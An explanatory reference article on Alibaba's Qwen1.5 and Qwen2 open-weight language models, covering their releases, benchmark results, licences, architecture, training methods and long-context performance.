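# Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 language models (2024)

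## What did Alibaba release as Qwen1.5 and Qwen2?

Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 are two generations of large language models that the Chinese technology company Alibaba published in 2024. Anyone could download them and run them on their own machines. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in stages from February to April, eventually in nine sizes. In June it replaced Qwen1.5 with Qwen2, which came in five sizes.

Qwen is the English name for Tongyi Qianwen, and also the name of the Alibaba team that develops it. Alibaba first released Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023, China Daily reported. The first downloadable models came out in August 2023, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2 sets new standards for open source language models*. They were small, with 7 billion parameters, and smaller organisations could use them for free, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China’s LLMs Open Up*. The team later extended this first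 generation to four sizes (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B), each with a base and a chat version. It also built a fifth size that it did not release.

### Basic terms

These models generate text by predicting the next token, adding it to the text, and repeating. A token is usually a word or part of a word. *Key Concepts*, a glossary in Qwen's documentation, gives the example of "tokenization", which Qwen models read as "token" and "ization". One token covers three or four characters of English, or a little under two of Chinese.

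Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Model names usually include a rounded count of them, so a 72B model has about 72 billion. The count determines how much hardware a user needs. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 72B model's parameters take up about 144 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold.

A base model has learned only to predict the next token, so it may well continue a question with more questions. The Qwen team advises against using its base models directly for text generation and suggests training them further first. Instruction-tuned models have already had such training and answer requests. The team named these versions "Chat" in Qwen1.5 and "Instruct" in Qwen2.

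An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. The Qwen team usually calls these models "open source", a looser use of the phrase than many programmers accept. Alibaba also has proprietary models, including Qwen Max, Qwen Plus and Qwen Turbo, whose weights it does not publish.

### The releases in order

| Date in 2024 | Generation | Sizes |
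|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Qwen1.5 | 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B, 7B, 14B, 72B |
| 28 March | Qwen1.5 | MoE-A2.7B (14B parameters stored, 2.7B activated) |
| Early April | Qwen1.5 | 32B |
| 25–26 April | Qwen1.5 | 110B |
| 6 or 7 June | Qwen2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B, 72B |

"MoE" stands for mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, so the model activates only some of its stored parameters for each token. Qwen2-57B-A14B is also a mixture-of-experts model. It stores 57 billion parameters and activates 14 billion per token.

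The news list that Qwen keeps on the code-sharing site GitHub is better evidence for this order than the Qwen1.5 launch post, which the team kept editing after publication. The post's introduction now mentions "six sizes" but lists eight, including the 32B and 110B models that came out two months later, while its conclusion still has the original six. The news list has entries for 5 February, 28 March and 6 June, but none for the two April models. Upload records on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, show that Qwen uploaded the 32B files between 1 and 5 April and the 110B model on 25 and 26 April. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen1.5 Chat 110B* also gives 25 April for the chat version. For Qwen2, Willison (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, gives 7 June, a day later than the team's own list.

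The team described Qwen1.5 as the "beta version of Qwen2", and Hugging Face's code library labels Qwen1.5 models as type "qwen2". Qwen1.5 lacked some planned features. Only its 32B and 110B models had grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, while every size of Qwen2 has it. Qwen2 also added training data in 27 more languages and a longer maximum input for some models. The *Qwen2 Technical Report*, published in July 2024, describes Qwen2 in more detail.

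Qwen2 came in fewer sizes than Qwen1.5, with none between 7B and 57B. This was a little odd, since in April Qwen had described about 30 billion parameters as the "sweet spot" between quality and cost. The team may have seen the new 57B-A14B model as a replacement for the old 32B one, since it compared the two. But the new model stores far more parameters, and users need enough memory for all of them. Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, brought back the 14B and 32B sizes.

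### Where Qwen1.5 stood in February 2024

The team compared its largest base model with Meta's Llama-2-70B, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Subject | Qwen1.5-72B | Llama-2-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 77.5 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 84.1 | 50.1 | – | 69.9 |
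| CMMLU | Exam questions in Chinese | 83.5 | 53.6 | – | 71.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 79.5 | 54.4 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 34.1 | 10.6 | 28.4 | 45.8 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 41.5 | 23.7 | 40.2 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 53.4 | 37.7 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 65.5 | 58.4 | – | 86.7 |

Qwen1.5-72B scored higher than Llama-2-70B on all eight tests, and higher than GPT-4 on the two in Chinese. But Llama 2 was already half a year old by then. Qwen1.5-72B compares less favorably with Mixtral, which activates only about 12 billion parameters per token but came close on several tests and scored higher on MBPP.

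The smaller Qwen1.5 models had mixed results against competitors. Mistral-7B scored higher than Qwen1.5-7B on MMLU, MBPP and BBH, with a 16-point lead on BBH. Qwen1.5-4B scored higher on MMLU than Microsoft's smaller Phi-2 (56.1 against 52.7) but solved fewer of the HumanEval programming problems (25.6% against 47.6%).

The team tested the chat models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges the answers. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat averaged 8.61 out of 10 on MT-Bench over three runs. The team placed it ahead of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and level with Mistral Medium, but wrote that it was "still significantly trailing behind GPT-4-Turbo". Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the team also reported answer lengths, which were about the same as GPT-4's and shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's.

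Other tests in the launch post show where that gap lay. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat picked the right software tool 95% of the time, close to GPT-4's 98%, and was much better than GPT-4 at not calling a tool when none was needed. It solved 73% of mathematical problems that required writing and running Python code, against GPT-4's 83%, and the team attributed the shortfall to weak coding. The largest difference was in a test of answering from retrieved documents that contain false statements, where the model scored 28% in English and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90%.

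### The 32B and 110B models

The 32B model was for people who found the 72B too slow and expensive to run and the 14B too weak, especially as an agent. Despite its smaller size, it scored close to the 72B on MMLU (73.4 against 77.5) and slightly higher on MATH and BBH. The team called the gap between the two chat versions "relatively small", which is fair for MT-Bench (8.30 against 8.61) but rather generous for AlpacaEval, where the 32B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 27.5% against the 72B's 36.6%.

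Qwen tested the base version of its 110B model on ten benchmarks, and it did better than the 72B on nine. The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the two were within half a point. The 110B's lead was 3 points on MMLU, 11 on HumanEval and more than 15 on MATH. It was also ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B, released a week earlier, on seven of the ten tests, though the team claimed only that it was "at least competitive". The chat version scored 8.88 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.85 for Llama 3 and 8.61 for the 72B.

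The team wrote that it had not changed its training recipe drastically, and attributed the 110B model's improvement to its size. That is plausible, but something else had probably improved between February and April as well, because the 32B model scored higher than the 72B on MATH and BBH with less than half the parameters. Those were two of the tests on which the 110B gained most. The team also saw Llama 3 as a sign of how much more training data could help, and promised to scale both data and model size in Qwen2. In June, Qwen2-72B outscored the 110B model on most tests with a third fewer parameters.

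The lead over Llama 3 also depended on how the team ran the tests. The team published scores for the same two models again in June, and the 110B still scored higher on the same seven tests, but its margin fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 on GSM8K and from 3.0 to 0.5 on MBPP. Differences of a few points in these tables are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

### Running the models

The team described Qwen1.5 as a small step in model quality and "a big step towards developer experience". The main change was in how the models load. Most developers run open-weight models through transformers, a free code library from Hugging Face. The library had no built-in support for the first Qwen models, so each download included its own Python code, and users had to set an option called "trust_remote_code" to let that code run on their computers. Many companies are wary of doing this. The team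 merged the Qwen1.5 code into the library, and from version 4.37.0 users no longer needed the option. The chat models also replaced their own special command with the library's standard one, so a program written for another model needed fewer changes to work with Qwen.

The team also published versions compressed by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but loses some accuracy. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the weights of the 72B model from about 144 gigabytes to about 36. The files came in three formats, GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF, to suit different programs. Qwen's collection on Hugging Face has 18 full-precision Qwen1.5 models (nine sizes, each as base and chat) and 31 compressed ones, all chat models. It also includes CodeQwen1.5, a 7B model for programming.

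Other projects supported the models early on. Companies could serve them to many users at once with vLLM, and individuals could run them on their own computers with llama.cpp or, with a single typed command, Ollama. Users could also train them further with Axolotl or LLaMA-Factory. People who did not want to run the models themselves could pay for access through Alibaba's DashScope or the American company Together. When the MoE model came out, however, only transformers and vLLM could run it, and users had to install a development version of transformers.

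### Licences

| Licence | Qwen1.5 models | Qwen2 models | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Qianwen research licence | 0.5B-Chat, 1.8B, 4B, 32B (base) | – | Only with a separate licence from Alibaba Cloud |
| Tongyi Qianwen licence | 7B, 72B, 110B, MoE-A2.7B, 32B-Chat | 72B (base and Instruct) | Allowed; separate licence above 100 million monthly users |
| Apache 2.0 | – | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B | Allowed |

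The smallest Qwen1.5 models had the strictest terms. Qwen put the 0.5B chat model under a research licence, and the pages for Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-4B have the same label. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) allows use for research or evaluation only and requires anyone with a commercial purpose to ask for a licence. Qwen (2024) chose the milder Tongyi Qianwen licence for the 72B model, Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. Qwen released the 32B base model for research but allowed commercial use of the chat version, so a company could build a product on the chat model but needed permission to train its own from the base.

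Qwen (2024) told readers of the project's GitHub page to check each model's licence, but said in the next sentence that it was "NOT necessary" to submit a request for commercial use. This was wrong for the models under the research licence.

The milder licence is still more restrictive than an open-source licence. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), a business may use, change and redistribute a model without paying, but must request a licence if its product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users, which few companies have. The agreement also forbids all users from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, except Qwen itself and models derived from it. For example, a laboratory could train Qwen1.5-72B further, but could not use its answers as training data for a Llama model. Chinese law governs the agreement, and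 the courts of Hangzhou have sole jurisdiction over disputes.

With Qwen2, the team moved every model below 72B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no user threshold and no rule about output. The team hoped this would speed up commercial use around the world. The two 72B models kept the older Qianwen licence, which confused some people. migtissera asked about it in *Licence?*, a question on one of Qwen's Hugging Face pages, after reading on Twitter that the model was under Apache 2.0 and finding the Qianwen licence instead. The reply confirmed that the 72B models were the exception.

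Alibaba later dropped the distinction, releasing all the open-weight Qwen3 models of 2025 under Apache 2.0. In August 2026 it returned to a similar distinction, releasing Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but putting licensing limits on the much larger Max model, as reported in eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

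## How were the models built and trained?

Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 are Transformers, like nearly all language models of the time. A Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, 80 of them in the 72B models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The main change between the two generations was in attention. The mixture-of-experts models differ from the others in the feed-forward part.

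### Grouped-query attention

Attention has several "heads" that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head adds to its result. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token:

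bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is needed because each head stores both a key and a value. In ordinary attention, every query head has its own key and value. Qwen1.5-72B seems to work this way. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from its chat version lists 64 query heads and 64 key-value heads. The head size is 128, and each number takes two bytes.

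In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key head and one value head. The configuration of Qwen2-72B on Hugging Face lists 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each key-value head. This makes the key-value cache an eighth of the size it would be if every query head had its own keys and values.

| | Qwen1.5-72B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
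| Query heads | 64 | 64 |
| Key-value heads | 64 | 8 |
| Cache per token | 2.5 MiB | 0.31 MiB |
| Cache for 32,768 tokens | 80 GiB | 10 GiB |

The difference matters most when serving many users, since each conversation needs its own cache. With Qwen1.5-72B, the caches for two texts of 32,768 tokens take up more memory than the model's parameters.

Sharing keys and values seems to make a model only slightly worse. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted Google's T5-XXL model by averaging the keys and values within each group, then training it for another 5% of its original steps. With eight groups, the average score on summarization, translation and question answering fell from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28. A single key-value head was slightly faster (0.24 seconds) but scored 46.6. Unlike Qwen models, T5 has a separate encoder for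 its input, but Ainslie and colleagues expected models without one to benefit more.

GQA was among the planned features missing from most Qwen1.5 models. On the page for Qwen1.5-72B, Qwen describes the omission as temporary.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

In a dense model, every token uses every parameter of the feed-forward networks, which hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces each of these networks with a set of smaller ones, the experts. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B has 64 experts in each layer. Four shared experts process every token, and a small component called the router chooses four of the other 60 for each token.

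Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, had combined small experts with shared ones in this way at the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a layer of this kind, a token goes through these steps:

1. The token arrives from the attention part as a list of numbers, $u$.
2. The router has a list of the same length, $e_i$, for each of the 60 routed experts. It multiplies $u$ by each $e_i$ to get a score, then converts the scores into positive numbers $s_i$ that add up to 1.
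3. The router keeps the four highest $s_i$ as weights $g_i$ and sets the other 56 weights to zero.
4. The four chosen experts and the four shared experts process the token. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds everything to $u$.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{FFN}_i$ for expert $i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(u \cdot e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u \cdot e_j)}, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \text{ is among the four highest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

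$$h = u + \sum_{\text{shared}} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u) + \sum_{\text{routed}} g_i \, \mathrm{FFN}_i(u)$$

Qwen's code differs slightly by running the four shared experts as a single network, four times as wide, and giving its output a learned weight as well.

The model stores 14.3 billion parameters but activates only 2.7 billion for each token, because a token skips 56 experts in each of the 24 layers. Each routed expert has a width of 1,408, according to the documentation of MindNLP, a code library for Huawei's MindSpore framework. An expert consists of three 2,048-by-1,408 matrices, or about 8.65 million parameters. The skipped experts hold 11.6 billion parameters in total, which is the whole difference between the two counts.

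Earlier mixture-of-experts (MoE) models such as Mixtral had eight large experts per layer and used two for each token, which allows 28 combinations. Qwen1.5-MoE uses four out of 60, which allows 487,635. This is meant to give each token a better-suited mix of experts, with each expert covering a narrower range of material.

Dai and colleagues tested whether this design improves a model by training models of 2 billion parameters on the same data, with the same number of activated parameters. A conventional layout with 16 experts had a prediction error of 1.867 on a standard collection of text, while a layout with one shared expert and 63 small ones had an error of 1.808. The conventional layout needed experts 1.5 times as large to do equally well. When they switched off the shared expert and used one more routed expert instead, the error rose to 2.414. The trained model therefore relied on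 its shared expert, though a model trained without one might not do so badly. Qwen says that 64 experts also worked better in its own experiments, which it did not publish.

### Starting from a dense model

The Qwen team built its first MoE model from Qwen-1.8B, a first-generation dense model, because early experiments suggested that training from scratch would be inefficient. In this method, called upcycling, the team made the experts out of pieces of the dense model's feed-forward networks. It also added some randomness to the experts' starting values, because a router has no basis for choosing between identical experts. The team found that with this randomness, the model learned faster and performed better by the end of training.

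### Did the small MoE model match a 7B model?

Qwen said the resulting model matched the best 7B models with a third of the activated parameters, but the scores only partly support this.

| Test | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| C-Eval | 79.2 | 74.1 |
| CMMLU | 79.2 | 73.1 |
| GSM8K | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| MATH | 21.9 | 20.3 |
| HumanEval | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| MBPP | 36.6 | 37.4 |
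| BBH | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Average over other languages | 40.8 | 45.2 |
| MT-Bench (chat versions, out of 10) | 7.17 | 7.60 |

The two base models are about even on the first eight tests. The MoE model is clearly ahead in Chinese and never more than two points behind. In other languages it is worse in all four categories Qwen tested, by about seven points each in mathematics and understanding, possibly because it began as a first-generation model, before the team's work on more languages.

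The chat version is also weaker, scoring 0.43 below Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on MT-Bench. Three runs of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat all scored between 7.55 and 7.66, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Qwen acknowledged that its chat model could be improved and planned to study how best to fine-tune MoE models.

Qwen reported that training the MoE model cost 75% less than training Qwen1.5-7B. Part of the saving comes from using fewer parameters per token. Excluding the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the MoE model activates 2.0 billion parameters and the 7B model 6.4 billion, which alone would cut computation by roughly 69%. The rest may come from upcycling, which let the team train on fewer tokens. But the team did not publish the number of tokens or make clear whether the 75% counts the cost of originally training Qwen-1.8B.

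The MoE model ran 1.74 times as fast as the 7B model, handling 2.01 requests per second against 1.15 on one Nvidia A100 processor, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. But it needs nearly twice the memory, about 29 gigabytes against 15 at two bytes per parameter. The speed is worth the extra memory for a company with large processors. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, the MoE model fits only if it is compressed, while the 7B model fits as it is.

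Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B also scored far higher than DeepSeekMoE 16B, which activates about as many parameters, with 62.5 against 45.0 on MMLU and 61.5 against 18.8 on GSM8K. The two models have a similar design, so the difference probably comes mostly from training data. Dai and colleagues trained DeepSeekMoE 16B on 2 trillion tokens.

### The larger MoE model in Qwen2

Qwen2-57B-A14B uses the same design on a larger scale. Each layer has eight shared experts and 64 routed experts. The router selects eight of the routed experts, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations.

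For this model, the team explained its upcycling method in more detail. It started from Qwen2-7B and copied each feed-forward network enough times to supply all the experts:

$$\text{copies} = \left\lceil \frac{n \times h_E}{h_{FFN}} \right\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $h_E$ is the width of one expert, $h_{FFN}$ is the width of the original network, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 64 experts of width 2,560 and an original width of 18,944, the result is 8.65, which rounds up to nine copies. The team shuffled the units within each copy so that experts cut from different copies would differ. It then cut out the experts, discarded what was left over, and replaced half of each expert's parameters with random values. Finally, it trained the new model on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

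The team expected this model to perform like a dense Qwen2 model with 30 billion parameters, but never released such a model, so outsiders could not check. The team instead compared it with Qwen1.5-32B, which it beat on most tests, including MMLU (76.5 against 74.3), HumanEval (53.0 against 43.3) and MATH (43.0 against 36.1). These gains are not all due to the design, because the new model also had newer training data. Yi-1.5-34B, a dense model from the Chinese company 01.AI, was well ahead of the new model on BBH (76.4 against 67.0) but behind it on programming.

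A comparison with Qwen2-7B, which the team did not make, is less flattering.

| Test | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-57B-A14B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.3 | 76.5 |
| BBH | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | 65.9 | 71.9 |
| HumanEval | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| GSM8K | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| MATH | 44.2 | 43.0 |

The MoE model stores about eight times as many parameters as the model it came from and activates twice as many. It performs better on knowledge tasks but hardly better on mathematics.

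Its speed advantage over the old 32B model is clearer. It handles 9.40 requests per second on two A100s, against 5.18 for Qwen1.5-32B, according to a copy of the model's page in the documentation of PaddleNLP, a language-model toolkit from Baidu.

### Training data

Alibaba trained Qwen1.5 on 3 trillion tokens and Qwen2 on 7 trillion, so at the same model size, training Qwen2 took more than twice as much computation. The team first published these figures in its July 2024 technical report on Qwen2. The Qwen1.5 launch post did not give the amount of training data.

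The team added text in more languages and much more code and mathematics. It used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor text and write new training text, and it tested different data mixtures on small models first. It also mixed in some examples of instructions and answers, so even the base models were trained on some of these before instruction training began.

Qwen2-72B scored 84.2 on MMLU and 51.1 on MATH, up from 77.5 and 34.1 for Qwen1.5-72B. The team credited added code and mathematics data for much of the improvement in those subjects. This is plausible, but the team published no experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of more data.

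The team relaxed its quality filter to assemble a set of 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on it was not significantly better than one trained on 7 trillion. Because the larger set also cost more to train on, the team used it only for the 0.5B model.

Qwen2-0.5B improved a great deal on its predecessor, scoring 45.4 on MMLU and 36.5 on GSM8K, where Qwen had reported 39.2 and 22.0 for Qwen1.5-0.5B. The team took the gains of its smallest models as evidence that more data still helps, which seems at odds with the 12-trillion-token experiment. Both could be true, because the step from 3 to 7 trillion tokens added carefully chosen text, while the step to 12 trillion added text that the stricter filter had rejected.

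The technical report leaves out most of what outsiders would need to judge the training data. It does not name the websites, books or datasets that the text came from, or give the shares of each language and subject or the amount of text that Qwen models generated. The data is not public, so outsiders cannot reproduce the models from scratch or search the training text for copyrighted works.

### From base model to assistant

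Qwen's post on Qwen1.5 covers instruction training in one sentence. It names two methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), but mistakenly calls the latter "Direct Policy Optimization". In PPO, the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The post does not describe the examples, the people who judged them or the scoring model.

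For Qwen2 the team explained much more. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. There were more than 500,000 examples, covering programming, mathematics, reasoning, role-play, safety and other skills, and the model went through them twice. People ranked answers from Qwen models of different sizes, but the team also wanted methods that needed less human work:

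- **Mathematics:** A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept those with the right final answer. This is called rejection sampling. Pairs of right and wrong solutions served as preference data.
- **Programming:** A model wrote both programs and tests, and the team ran the programs to see which ones passed. It checked instructions such as a length limit in a similar way, with short programs.
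- **Writing:** The team took literary works in the public domain and had a model write instructions to which they could be the answer.
- **Safety and values:** The team compiled a list of principles, then had models write some answers that followed them and others that broke them.

Such checks take few resources, but they can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right number and incorrect code that passes a badly written test.

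The next stage was DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to the same request $x$: a preferred one, $y_w$, and a rejected one, $y_l$. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, a paper by members of the Qwen team, give the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

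$\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed copy made before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. At the start the two models are the same, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even if both become less likely. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the fixed copy.

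The team ran DPO in two rounds. The offline round used pairs of better and worse answers that the team had collected in advance. In the online round, the current model generated several answers to each request and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair, so that training targeted mistakes the model was still making.

Training of this kind often makes a model more pleasing but worse at other tasks, a loss known as the "alignment tax". Lu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ protected benchmark scores but lowered ratings of the model's answers. Averaging the model's parameters with those from before DPO had much the same drawback.

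Their solution, which the team used for Qwen2, does a little of this averaging at every step:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the parameter update from DPO, and $\tau$ is the total change that supervised fine-tuning made to the base model. $F$ keeps a random selection of the values and sets the rest to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two changes. Each step moves the model partly towards preferred answers and partly in the direction of its earlier training. In tests on Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 models, this gave better overall results than ordinary training or one-off averaging. The largest of those models had 8 billion parameters, and the team did not publish a comparison of Qwen2-72B with and without the method.

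The instruction-tuned Qwen2-72B scored 69.0 on MATH, 18 points more than its base model, while the chat version of Qwen1.5-72B scored only 8 points more than its own base. The comparison is rough because the team tests base and instruction-tuned models differently, but it suggests that the new mathematics examples helped. The new methods helped the 7B model less with following precise instructions, where it was far behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team planned to fix this with better post-training data.

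## How well did Qwen2 handle long documents, many languages and unsafe requests?

Qwen2-72B worked well on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, the longest in its training, but was much less reliable at the 131,072 tokens Alibaba advertised. The evidence on languages and safety is weaker because most of it comes from small tests that the Qwen team ran itself.

### From 4,096 tokens to 131,072

Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report*, the team used a context length of 4,096 tokens for most of pre-training, then raised it to 32,768 in the final phase and added many more long texts. Two methods that require no further training, YARN and Dual Chunk Attention (DCA), extended the limit to 131,072 tokens (usually written 128K, where K is 1,024), roughly the length of a novel.

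Qwen claimed a context length of 128K tokens for only the 7B and 72B Instruct models. It claimed 64K for the mixture-of-experts model and 32K for the two smallest models. Even with grouped-query attention, the KV cache for a single 128K-token text takes up 40 GiB on the 72B model.

The first step was to change how the model represents positions. Attention alone does not account for word order, so Qwen models encode it with rotary position embedding. This method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, the positions of the two tokens then affect the result only through the distance between them.

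Each pair turns at its own speed. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the number of tokens that a pair needs for one full turn:

$$\lambda_d = 2\pi\, b^{2d/|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the head size (128 in Qwen2-72B), $d$ numbers the pairs from 0 to 63, and $b$ is a setting called the base. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, so the model can use it to distinguish close neighbours, and it can use the slowest pairs to distinguish tokens far apart.

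Longer texts cause trouble because they turn the slow pairs to angles that never occurred in training. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so it turns by at most 27 degrees in a text of 4,096 tokens but by up to 217 degrees in one of 32,768. The team raised the base to 1,000,000, so that 32,768 tokens turn this pair by only about 2 degrees. Long texts in the last phase of pre-training let the model adjust to the new speeds.

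### YARN and DCA

YARN slows the pairs further, but not all by the same amount. For a text $s$ times as long as those in training, it changes each pair's speed $\theta$ to:

$$\theta' = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta}{s} + \gamma\,\theta$$

For Qwen2, $s$ is 4. Fast pairs have $\gamma = 1$ and keep their speed, because slowing them would blur the order of neighbouring words. Pairs that do not complete a turn within the training length have $\gamma = 0$ and slow to a quarter of their speed. The rest fall in between. With the cut-offs that Peng and colleagues recommend for Llama models, 24 of Qwen2-72B's 64 pairs would keep their speed, 24 would slow to a quarter and 16 would slow by less.

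YARN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, about 1.3 when $s$ is 4, which gives the best-matching tokens more weight. Peng and colleagues found the formula for this constant by experiment on Llama models.

A fixed value of $s$ can make a model slightly worse on short texts. Software can avoid this by adjusting $s$ to the length of each text, but not all programs do. Qwen gives separate instructions for deploying the 7B model on long texts, so users may not get the full 128K by default.

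DCA leaves the speeds alone and renumbers the tokens. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, some of them at Alibaba, explain it with a model trained on 10 tokens, which therefore knows distances from 0 to 9. DCA cuts a longer text into chunks of six tokens and numbers the keys in every chunk from 0 to 5. The number it gives to a query depends on which chunk the query is looking at:

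- **The same chunk:** The query has its own number, from 0 to 5, so all distances are correct.
- **The chunk just before:** The first four queries have the numbers 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the other two also have 9. This keeps the distances correct for the nearest tokens.
- **Any earlier chunk:** Every query has the number 9, so the distance always comes out between 4 and 9.

No distance exceeds 9, however long the text is. But the distances are less precise, because two tokens at the same place in two distant chunks appear equally far away. If the text fits into one chunk, DCA changes nothing.

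### Finding one fact, and harder tests

The Qwen team's main evidence for the 128K claim was the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one fact planted in a long text. The Qwen team wrote that the 72B model handled the task "flawlessly" at 128K and the 7B model nearly so. The test was small, with two examples at each text length for each tenth of the text where the fact could be planted. It is also easy, because the question usually shares words with the planted fact and the model can ignore the rest of the text.

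The team published results on two harder tests in July. NeedleBench plants two to five facts in a long text, and the model has to combine them. The 72B model scored 91.9 at 8K tokens and 90.3 at 128K, while the 7B model fell from 87.1 to 66.3. LV-Eval has 11 sets of questions that also require several pieces of evidence, and both models' scores fell as the text got longer.

| LV-Eval score | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
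|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 58.8 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| The same without YARN and DCA | 58.8 | 56.7 | 42.9 | 31.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 46.9 | 42.1 | 36.6 | 34.7 |
| The same without YARN and DCA | 49.8 | 46.9 | 28.0 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| ChatGLM4-9B-1M | 46.4 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 40.4 | 37.0 |

YARN and DCA clearly help, and the 72B model can still make some use of texts twice as long as the claimed limit. But the 7B model's score falls by about a quarter as texts grow from 16K to 128K tokens. From 64K on, it scores lower than ChatGLM4-9B-1M, a Chinese model of similar size with a claimed limit of a million tokens. The team considered LV-Eval's original scoring too strict and counted keywords in the answers instead, so these scores are not comparable with other published LV-Eval scores.

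In *RULER*, an independent test, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia gave models 13 artificial tasks, with 500 examples of each at every length. In some tasks, the model must search for several planted items or search among many similar distractors. In others, it must follow a chain of variables, pick out the most common words in a list, or answer questions from a few relevant paragraphs among many irrelevant ones. Hsieh and colleagues call a length "effective" if the model scores above 85.6, the older Llama-2-7B's score at 4K.

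| RULER score | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 96.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 96.6 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| ChatGLM4-9B-1M | 94.7 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |

By this standard, Qwen2-72B has an effective length of 32K, a quarter of the claimed 128K. It matched GPT-4 up to that length, but at 128K it was far behind a model with an eighth as many parameters.

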